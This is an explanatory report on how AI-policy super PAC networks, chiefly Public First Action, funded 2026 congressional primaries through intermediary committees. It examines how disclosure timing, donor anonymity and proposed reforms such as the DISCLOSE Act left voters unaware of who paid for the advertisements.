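On 30 June 2026, Democrats in Colorado's 8th Congressional District chose Manny Rutinel over Shannon Bird as their nominee. A Republican had won the seat by about 2,000 votes in 2024, according to KUNC's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026). Both candidates had served in the state legislature, where Rutinel sponsored the Colorado AI Act and Bird opposed it as a threat to innovation. The state later replaced the act with weaker rules.

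Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a political committee that works to elect Latinos. The fund spent $1 million on ads for Rutinel and $1 million on ads against Bird. Neither group disclosed the gift before the vote, and Transformer reported it the next day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | News breaks that Latino Victory Fund is endorsing Rutinel |
| 8 June 2026 | Latino Victory announces a $1 million campaign for Rutinel |
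| 9 June | The first advertisements run |
| 10 June | The fund reports $1 million of spending to the FEC |
| 16 June | The second set of advertisements runs |
| 30 June | Primary election |
| 1 July | Transformer reports Public First Action's $2 million |
| 20 July | The fund's report on money received in June is due |

The fund belongs to an organisation that the actress Eva Longoria co-founded in 2014, and was not a front set up for this race. Roll Call's *Latino Victory Fund backs 4 new House Democratic candidates* (2025) reported its endorsement of Rutinel eight months before the advertisements ran.

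Latino Victory Fund's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) reached the FEC in the early hours of 10 June, so anyone could look up the spending almost three weeks before the vote. It listed $500,000 supporting Rutinel and $500,000 opposing Bird, each made up of $250,000 for television, $240,000 for digital advertising and $10,000 for text messages. But committees don't have to report on this form where they got the money.

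That information belongs in the fund's monthly reports. Monthly filers, unlike quarterly filers, don't have to file an extra report before a primary. The fund would have had to report a May gift by 20 June, ten days before the vote. Transformer wrote on 1 July that the fund still had until later that month to disclose the payment, so the money must have arrived in June.

A careful reader of the filings could have seen that a donor was missing from them. The fund had $912,725 at the end of April, according to its report for that month, and had raised only $363,456 since January. It could hardly have bought $2 million of advertising in June without a lot of new money. But nothing in those filings indicated that the money came from an AI group.

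Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, Public First Action's spokesperson, confirmed the gift when Transformer asked, and said he expected the fund to include it in its next FEC report. He said his group "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that the fund had decided which ads to run. That leaves open whether the two groups had discussed the race. The fund spent exactly as much on the race as Public First Action had given it. Neither the fund nor Rutinel's campaign responded to Transformer.

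Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center who used to work in the FEC's enforcement division, told Transformer that routing money through a PAC with its own electoral history was relatively uncommon. Transformer had described the tactics to her without naming the groups. She compared the practice to "pop-up" super PACs, which form so close to an election that they don't have to name their donors until afterwards. In her view, somebody who does this takes the reporting deadlines into account, so that the transfer "remains hidden until after the election".

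The timing alone doesn't prove that, since any group would pay for advertising in June before a 30 June primary. Ports also gave more ordinary reasons for using such a committee, which may be better at turning out voters and more welcome in a district where 40 percent of residents are Latino. Transformer added another possible reason. The New York Times had reported that House Majority PAC, the Democrats' main House super PAC, had discouraged the leading AI groups from spending in the race. Giving through Latino Victory Fund could have helped Public First Action avoid a quarrel with the party, whether or not it wanted voters to know about the money.

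The advertisements that Transformer found online didn't mention AI either. They were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights, and one attacked Bird over a vote on police cooperation with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The choice of subject may have come from Rutinel's campaign. Candidates may not coordinate with super PACs, but many post instructions for them on public web pages, which is known as "redboxing". Colorado Newsline (2026) found that Rutinel's campaign had asked on its page for all video to "tell voters what Bird's ICE vote did". Bird's campaign posted similar instructions. So the sponsors weren't necessarily trying to hide their interest in AI, but viewers still couldn't learn of it from the advertisements.

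Voters could learn more from the news than from the advertisements. Six days before the vote, Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026) reported that outside groups with technology ties had spent $5.5 million on television advertisements in the race. (The figure matches Transformer's from April by coincidence.) Axios linked the spending to Rutinel's support for AI regulation and named some of the people behind it, including the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Bird responded that "our district isn't for sale". Axios counted Latino Victory Fund's $2 million in the total but did not name Public First. Voters could therefore know that AI money was in the race, and roughly why, without knowing that the main AI safety group had paid for the largest single part of it.

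That piece probably didn't decide the result. Rutinel had been the favourite on the prediction market Kalshi since December, had raised nearly twice as much as Bird, and won by roughly 30 points, according to Semafor's *Democratic group offers Colorado primary postmortem* (2026). But voters may also want to know whom the winner has reason to thank, and a candidate can be just as grateful for help after an easy win.

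Routing money through another committee also makes the network's spending harder to follow after the vote. Citation Needed ranks candidates by how much the three Public First super PACs spent to help or defeat them. Rutinel isn't among the top eight because another committee bought the advertisements. The $2 million for that race would have ranked second, behind the $13.2 million the network spent to support Alex Bores in New York.

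### The same route without the secrecy

Earlier in the year, Public First had supported Scott Wiener, a California state senator known for his AI safety bills, through a PAC funded by the investor Garry Tan and other technology figures. The public learned of that support well before election day, according to Transformer. Voters can therefore find out who is funding an ad before they vote, even when one group pays another to run it.

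Public First Action could have done something similar in Colorado by issuing a press release when it made the gift. It did make an announcement on the day of the vote, but that was about the $80 million it said it had raised. Even if it had fully disclosed the transfer, voters could have traced the money only to Public First Action, whose own donors would have stayed unnamed in both races.

### Advertisements that critics called Anthropic's

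In North Carolina, the spender was publicly known. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in the 3 March primary against Nida Allam, a county commissioner. Foushee won by 49.2 percent to 48.2. Allam told The Intercept (*Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?*, 2026) that this money and spending by the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had helped tip the race. Nobody can prove that, but the one-point margin makes it much more plausible than a similar claim about Colorado would be.

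The $1.6 million for the advertisements came mostly or entirely from donors other than Anthropic, because of a restriction on Anthropic's gift. Neither organisation revealed that restriction until April, and critics treated the advertisements as Anthropic's. Six days before the vote, Dayen (2026) wrote that the company had "staked" the PAC associated with Public First with $20 million. Allam was still calling it an Anthropic-backed network in May.

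Many voters in North Carolina had probably heard that the money came from Anthropic, which was wrong and therefore worse than hearing no name at all. The mistake was natural, since Anthropic was the nonprofit's only known donor and the February transfers to the super PAC did not have to appear in a filing until 15 April. If Public First Action had named the donors, or if either organisation had mentioned the restriction, critics would have had to argue about the people who actually paid. They could still have made the weaker but reasonable charge that Anthropic's gift freed up other donors' money.

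Confusion about the funding continued after the correction. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) described Anthropic as "backing super PACs". A report carried by WYSU (2026) more accurately said the $20 million went to "a related nonprofit". The Texas Tribune (2026) made a different mistake in April. It wrote that records showed AI-linked super PACs in Texas to be "largely funded by pro-AI tech executives", which is true of Leading the Future's committees but not of Jobs and Democracy PAC or Defending Our Values PAC, both of which it gave as examples of the super PACs' bland names.

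The Foushee race also shows why knowing who the donors are helps voters judge motive. Dayen noted that Foushee was one of three co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, and that the group was also running advertisements for another co-chair, Josh Gottheimer. On that reading, the network was courting lawmakers with influence over AI policy. Allam had supported a moratorium on building AI data centres, so someone who knew only that Public First wanted stricter AI rules might have expected it to prefer her. The network could answer that a data centre moratorium has little to do with making AI models safe. Voters would find that answer easier to believe if the donors had no stake in an AI company than if they worked for a company that needs data centres.

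### Advertisements about everything except AI

The Rutinel advertisements were typical in subject. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns about midterm candidates and found that the AI networks' advertisements often don't mention AI. In Texas, for example, Defending Our Values PAC supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy PAC supported the Democrat Colin Allred. The advertisements took opposite positions on Donald Trump to suit each party's voters, and neither mentioned AI. Leading the Future's committees did the same.

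Interest groups commonly advertise on whatever subject will win votes, and they have little reason to talk about AI if voters care more about immigration. Viewers could guess what the backers of an advertisement for AI safeguards wanted even without a donor list, but when the advertisement is about ICE or Trump, they have only the committee's name as a clue.

Ports told The Intercept that splitting a network into a Democratic and a Republican arm is less deceptive than using pop-up committees, but still misleading, because a Republican voter is less likely to trust a group that also supports Democrats. Allam suspected that the Public First network had split for that reason.

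A reader commenting on Transformer's Colorado article pointed out that the reporting gap hid the source of the money and the content of the advertisements hid the motive. Earlier disclosure can reveal the source, but it helps voters understand the motive only if the disclosed name means something to them. A Colorado voter would have learned more about why the money was there from the name "Public First Action" than from "Latino Victory Fund", and might have learned still more from the names of Public First Action's donors.

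### The watchdogs' view of the rules

The Campaign Legal Center sees the deeper problem as the law itself, which both networks take advantage of. Its September 2026 report, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, groups OpenAI's leaders, Andreessen Horowitz's founders and Anthropic as "Big AI", a very small set of interests spending heavily to choose their own regulators. The center argues that they are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent for years to fend off strict oversight. It recommends stronger disclosure and better enforcement of the rule that super PACs must be independent of candidates. It also wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending.

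Grouping the two networks together goes too far in one respect, because they spend against each other and the report's complaint that the industry drowns out public worries about AI fits Leading the Future better than Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards. But the comparison is fair on disclosure. Public First Action's structure obscures who funds it, and the center's complaint to the FEC concerns payments by Leading the Future's affiliates to Delaware companies, which obscure where the money goes.

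Rivera-Rodriguez gave The Intercept the group's fullest defence so far. He said that Public First Action and the three super PACs make every disclosure the law requires, and that their advertisements include the required statement of who paid. He would welcome "a broader conversation about transparency in political spending", starting with the sums that large technology companies spend against AI regulation. The group did not intend to name its donors in the meantime. He may well be right that the group complies with the law, but this also supports the watchdogs' point, since a group can meet every requirement without telling voters where its money originally came from.

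Under the timing rules, a pop-up super PAC can spend heavily before an election and not name its donors until afterward. Three new committees with names like Elect Chicago Women spent millions this way before the March primaries in Illinois. Reports filed after the vote showed that AIPAC's super PAC had funded two of them, and that one of those two had passed $1 million to the third. In May, a committee called Lead Left spent more than $3 million on advertisements in three states, some of them for a Democratic candidate in Texas whom party leaders had condemned for antisemitic remarks. Mullen (2026) found in *Wyoming’s ties to super PAC suspected of helping GOP* that Lead Left had paid most of the money to a Wyoming company less than two months old. Democrats accused Republicans of funding the committee to get weak opponents.

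Neither AI network has relied on pop-up super PACs in this sense. The closest case is the data centre super PAC Building the Future, which is linked to Leading the Future and had reported no donors when people voted in November.

Late disclosure can also reveal very little. In Colorado's Senate primary, a group called Our Future Colorado registered on 1 June, received $200,000 two weeks later, spent nearly all of it supporting Senator John Hickenlooper, and filed to close down on 6 July. It reported one donor, ModSquad Action, according to States Newsroom. ModSquad Action is a 501(c)(4) that doesn't disclose its donors.

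### What the proposed laws would change

Two members of Congress, Jason Crow of Colorado and Chris Deluzio of Pennsylvania, introduced a bill against pop-up PACs in June 2026. HuffPost's *Democrats Are Taking Aim At One Of The Most Deceptive Practices* (2026) reports that the bill would require a PAC that receives more than $1,000 in the last 20 days before an election to disclose the gift within 48 hours. The 20-day window suits committees that file quarterly, because it begins where their pre-election reports end.

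The bill would have worked less well in Colorado than in North Carolina. The last 20 days before Colorado's 30 June vote began on 10 June, a day after the first advertisements ran. If the money for those advertisements had already arrived, the 48-hour rule would not have applied to it. Because Latino Victory Fund files monthly, no pre-primary report would have covered it either. The rule would have applied to any money that arrived later, which may include the money for the second $1 million. In North Carolina, Public First Action made its gifts to Jobs and Democracy PAC between 17 and 24 February, all within 20 days of the vote, so voters could have read about them by 26 February.

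In both states, however, the name voters read would have been "Public First Action". For them to learn who funded the group, Congress would have to require original-source disclosure, which would make a group report who first supplied its election money, however many organisations have passed it along. Arizona voters adopted such a law for state elections in 2022. It requires that donors be notified and given a chance to opt out before a group spends their money on campaign advertising, which would address the concern that people gave to a nonprofit expecting privacy.

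The main federal proposal is the DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats have introduced repeatedly since 2010. Recent versions work roughly like this:

1. A nonprofit that spends more than $10,000 on elections must report to the FEC within 24 hours.
2. Giving money to a group that the nonprofit knows will spend it on elections generally counts as election spending.
3. The report names everyone who gave the nonprofit $10,000 or more during the election cycle.
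4. If the nonprofit pays for its election work from a separate account, it names only the large donors to that account.
5. A donor who forbids election use in writing stays off the list, provided that the nonprofit keeps the gift apart from its election money.

The second step would have covered Public First Action's gifts to its own super PACs and to Latino Victory Fund. The fifth would have left Anthropic off the list of donors behind the Foushee advertisements if the nonprofit had kept the company's gift separate. Reporters in North Carolina would then have had that list before the vote.

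| | Rutinel advertisements | Foushee advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Named before the vote under current rules | Latino Victory Fund | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Added by the pop-up bill | Public First Action, for gifts made from 10 June | Public First Action |
| Added by the DISCLOSE Act | Public First Action's large donors of election money | Public First Action's large donors of election money |

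None of these proposals would require an advertiser to explain its motive or mention AI. A voter who saw the donors' names would still have to work out what those donors wanted, probably with a reporter's help.

### Objections, and the FEC's part

The most familiar objection is donors' interest in privacy, which the DISCLOSE Act's exemption for people facing serious threats only partly answers. A more practical objection is that groups adapt to new rules. Melat Kiros, a Democratic candidate for another Colorado House seat, supported a bill against redboxing but told Colorado Newsline that banning one workaround "won't fix a fundamentally broken system". The same problem could arise with disclosure rules. If gifts in the last 20 days become public, donors can give a day earlier. Original-source rules are harder to avoid because they require tracing money through each extra group, but they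 also require more record-keeping from nonprofits that do only a little election work.

Kiros would rather abolish super PACs. Maine voters approved something in between, a $5,000 limit on gifts to them, and a federal appeals court heard arguments about it on 29 July, according to Mohapatra (2026). A similar limit in federal elections would have prohibited a $2 million gift to Latino Victory Fund. But it conflicts with the reasoning of *SpeechNow*, the 2010 ruling that created super PACs, and it would also stop larger gifts that donors make openly.

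All of these bills are unlikely to pass. HuffPost gave the pop-up bill little chance of quickly becoming law, although Congress could add it to a larger package. Democrats largely united behind such a package under President Biden, but it failed when Senators Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema refused to weaken the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills.

A new law would also need enforcing, and the FEC still lacked a quorum in late October 2026. Its staff continue to publish reports and query mistakes, as they did with Jobs and Democracy PAC, so the public can still learn from honest filers. But committees that file late or lie have less to fear, because the FEC can't fine them without a quorum. Even a fine may not be enough, since Mohapatra argues that the backers of one super PAC had considered it worth paying to stay anonymous until the election. Complainants can go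 to court if the agency doesn't act within 120 days, but a case will rarely end before the election it concerns.

Public First Action's gift was legal on the known facts, and Latino Victory Fund had until 20 July to report it, so a fully staffed FEC would not have helped Colorado's voters.

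## What has come out about the donors since April 2026

By the end of September 2026, Public First Action had given its super PACs more than four times the amount Transformer counted in April. Sixteen people, most of them employees of AI companies, had also given the super PACs about $4.3 million under their own names. The nonprofit has still not named any of its donors.

### The transfers after April

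Transformer's figure of "at least $5.5m" was out of date when it was published. Citation Needed lists a $3 million gift on 16 April, a week earlier, that had brought the total to $8.55 million.

Public filings available by 1 July showed that Public First Action had given more than $11 million to the three committees. The latest of those filings covered only the period to 3 June, and the true total was probably at least $17 million. One of the committees, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent $16.65 million supporting Alex Bores and Valerie Foushee, whose primaries were both over by 23 June. Its other sources could have covered only about $5.3 million of that. Unless it bought advertising on credit, the remaining $11.3 million came from Public First Action, which had also given nearly $6 million to the other two committees.

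| Recipient | From Public First Action by 31 March | By 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $2.65 million | $15.40 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $1.90 million | $7.94 million |
| Public First PAC | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Total | $5.55 million | $24.34 million |

All the growth went to the two committees that buy advertising. Defending Our Values PAC's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that the PAC had $483,851 left on 3 June. The nonprofit had sent it about $3 million more by the end of September. The totals don't include the $2 million the nonprofit gave to Latino Victory Fund.

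Koltai gave the same three amounts on 2 November, the day before the election. Gifts received between 15 October and 23 November belong in the post-election reports due on 3 December, which can include a lot of late money. For example, MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump, listed $9.9 million received in that period in its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), filed on 3 December.

The Public First committees probably didn't need much new money for the general election. Together they had about $1.8 million at the end of September. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), which covers spending through 11 November, counts only about $1.1 million of general-election advertising by the network in races with a declared winner. Most of the network's $26.8 million total had gone into primaries. A large late gift is still possible, but most of it would have paid for something after the election.

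### The people who gave openly

Six people had donated openly by April, including Peter Lofgren, Michael Cohen and Jan Leike, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended.

The next reports changed that list considerably. Public First's *FEC Form 3X* (2026), which covers April to June, lists $3.41 million from eight people, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The table adds these gifts to those in Transformer's tracker for all three super PACs.

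| Donor | Employer listed | Total to 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 |
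| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |
| Steven Adler | Clear-Eyed AI | $10,000 |
| Six others, including one employee each of Anthropic and OpenAI | | $18,150 |
| Total | | $4,308,050 |

Amodei got the headlines, but Lofgren gave slightly more. (Lofgren's June gift was $999,900. The report puts Lofgren's total to that committee for the year at an even $1 million, so an earlier gift of $100 was probably too small to list.)

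Six Anthropic employees gave about $3.36 million, or 78 percent of the money from named donors. Employees of four large AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) together gave 86 percent. Citation Needed's figure of $3,154,900 for Anthropic staff is lower because it covers only their gifts to Public First PAC.

These names give voters some of the information that Transformer said they lacked. People who suspect that the network serves Anthropic's interests can now point to donations from the company's chief executive and five of its staff. The same list also fits the view that the network's support comes from worried AI researchers, since most of these donors build AI systems and are paying to have their own industry regulated. The filings don't show which motive mattered more.

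Amodei's gift also resembles the Brockmans' "personal capacity" donations to Leading the Future, because both put some distance between a company and its leader's politics. Anthropic says its corporate gifts can't go to elections, while its chief executive gives personally to a super PAC. The Brockmans gave $25 million, 25 times as much as Amodei.

### Named donors whom voters still could not see

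Even when donors gave openly, voters did not necessarily learn their names in time. Amodei gave to Public First PAC on 4 May. The PAC bought no advertising of its own, and its next report after April was the quarterly one. It filed that report at 11.10 p.m. on 15 July, the day it was due. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported the gift the next day, more than ten weeks after Amodei made it.

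Five more gifts, totaling $2.4 million, arrived between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June Public First PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily on Bores. New York voted on 23 June, and the donors' names became public three weeks later. On election day, New York Democrats could not find out who these donors were, or who had given to the nonprofit, whose donors have still not been made public.

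One improvement in the second-quarter filing is that all the money Public First PAC received from April to June came from individuals, not the nonprofit, so it can be traced to a short list of people. This is close to one remedy for the secrecy, which is for donors who want to influence elections to give directly to a super PAC. Neither the group nor the donors have said they were responding to the criticism. The change did not last, as Public First PAC reported no new donations between July and September.

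### How much of the money has a name

The three super PACs had received about $28.65 million from outside donors by 30 September, excluding transfers between the committees. The nonprofit supplied $24.34 million of that, and named people supplied the other $4.31 million, or 15 percent.

At the end of March, between 8 and 14 percent of the money had a named donor, depending on how many of the smaller gifts to the partisan committees had arrived by then. That share has since risen slightly at best. The dollar gap has widened a great deal, because the money without a named donor grew by almost $19 million and the money with one grew by less than $4 million.

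The nonprofit supplied the other 85 percent. None of the four big party super PACs had taken more than 35 percent of its money from an affiliated nonprofit by the end of June.

The calculation leaves out about $1 million of Jobs and Democracy PAC's reported receipts, which don't match any donor in Transformer's tracker. Some of this money probably wasn't donated. The PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026) explains that the committee had recorded an advertising firm's refund among its receipts. Counting the whole $1 million as outside money would lower the named share only slightly, to 14.5 percent.

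Using an out-of-date count makes a much bigger difference. Citation Needed's page shows that the network raised $12.9 million, and named people gave a third of that. But its list of the nonprofit's gifts stops at 16 April. The page also shows Jobs and Democracy PAC spending $16 million after raising $2.9 million, which suggests that some contributions are missing. Nearly all the missing money came from the nonprofit, so the count makes the network look more open about its donors than it is.

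### What the group says about its other donors

On 30 June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million since its launch, including $20 million in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its original $20 million.

Almost none of that late surge appears in the super PACs' reports. Public First PAC, which received most of the named money, listed only one gift in those ten days, $5,000 from the Anthropic researcher Adam Jermyn. Named gifts to the other two committees total about $400,000 for the whole period to September. If the $20 million had been received and not just pledged, nearly all of it must have gone to the nonprofit.

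The group did not say whether its $80 million included gifts made directly to the super PACs. If it did, unnamed donors had given the nonprofit at least $55 million by the end of June, after subtracting those gifts and Anthropic's $20 million. The nonprofit gave about $26.3 million to its own super PACs and Latino Victory Fund. That leaves roughly $29 million from unnamed donors, which the group may have spent on polling, issue advertising or staff, or may still have.

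Carson told CNBC in July that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. By 1 December, Transformer's trackers for Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC listed only 16 candidates between them. Without the group's accounts, outsiders can't tell whether it scaled back its plans or worked through other committees, as it did in Colorado.

Carson also gave the only description of the unnamed donors, telling CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had donated. The filing that came out six days later partly supports him, since it lists Woolverton of Google DeepMind and Dillon Bowen, an OpenAI employee who gave $5,000. None of the named donors lists X as an employer, so any gift from an X employee either went to the nonprofit or was too small for a super PAC to itemise.

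Carson's list, as CNBC reported it, did not mention Anthropic's employees, who had just given Public First PAC more than $3 million. CNBC may have asked only about other companies or left out part of his answer. Still, a reader on 9 July would have thought that support was spread across Anthropic's competitors, when most of the money from named donors came from Anthropic's staff.

Carson also didn't say in that remark how much these employees gave. It would be true whether one engineer gave $100 or an executive gave $10 million. Voters would learn far more from the number of donors, the size of the largest gifts and the share from people in the AI industry, but the group has published none of these.

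### Anthropic's second $20 million

On 21 July Anthropic announced another $20 million for Public First Action, bringing its donations to $40 million. This time it included the restriction in the announcement. Anthropic said both gifts were exclusively for public education and policy work, and that the nonprofit could not spend either on helping or hurting candidates in federal, state or local races.

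The April statement had mentioned only federal elections, so the nonprofit could have spent Anthropic's money on a race for governor or a state legislature. The July wording rules that out. The change could matter because states have passed much of the AI regulation that the two networks are fighting over. The new wording doesn't mention ballot measures, which have no candidates, and it leaves open whether the group may use the money for an ad that praises a politician without asking for votes.

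Anthropic also handled the disclosure better than in February, because reporters did not have to ask for the terms. A spokesman for the group had already confirmed to CNBC the limit on the first gift.

If the nonprofit kept to the restriction, all $24.34 million it gave its super PACs came from donors other than Anthropic. The nonprofit's claimed fundraising would easily cover that amount. But Anthropic's money may have become more useful to the electoral side as the transfers grew. Under the cautious 40 percent limit on political spending, a group that gives $26.3 million to election committees in a year must spend about $39.5 million on other work. Anthropic's $40 million would meet that requirement almost exactly if the group spent it all on education and policy during 2026.

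### What the tax return will show

Public First Action had not changed its policy on naming donors by the November election. In April it declined to discuss its donors, and it later said that it makes every disclosure the law requires. However, the FEC questioned whether Jobs and Democracy PAC had filed some of its 48-hour spending reports on time. The PAC acknowledged the concern in August and said that it had introduced new procedures.

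The next document likely to reveal much about the nonprofit's money is its annual tax return, Form 990.

If Public First Action uses the calendar year, its return for 2026 is due on 17 May 2027, and an automatic extension would move the deadline to 15 November 2027, a year after the election. The return for 2025 would cover only the group's first months, including a single gift of $50,000 to the super PACs.

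The 2026 return should contain several things that outsiders have had to estimate:

- The group's total income, spending and remaining assets, which will allow a check on Carson's fundraising figures.
- Its spending on political campaigns, including a list of the political organisations it paid and how much each received. With total spending, this will show how close the group came to the limit on political work.
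- Any political contributions that it received and promptly passed on to a political organisation, which the form separates from payments out of the group's own funds.
- The size of each large donor's contributions, on an attachment called Schedule B.

Schedule B covers anyone who gave $5,000 or more during the year. A 501(c)(4) has to make the amounts public, but it may leave out names and addresses. Since 2020 it has not had to give those to the IRS, only keep them in its own records. Sludge's *Dark Money* (2026) makes the same general point about a different nonprofit that funds Democratic groups, saying it "will never be required to disclose its donors."

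The amounts alone could still show how broad the network's support is, which is one of the main questions about it. A $40 million contribution would plainly be Anthropic's. If four or five other contributions made up most of the rest, the "backlash" that the group described in June came mainly from a few very rich people. Hundreds of contributions of $10,000 or $50,000 would make its account of broad support much more credible. Either way, the return would not show which donors' money went to the super PACs.
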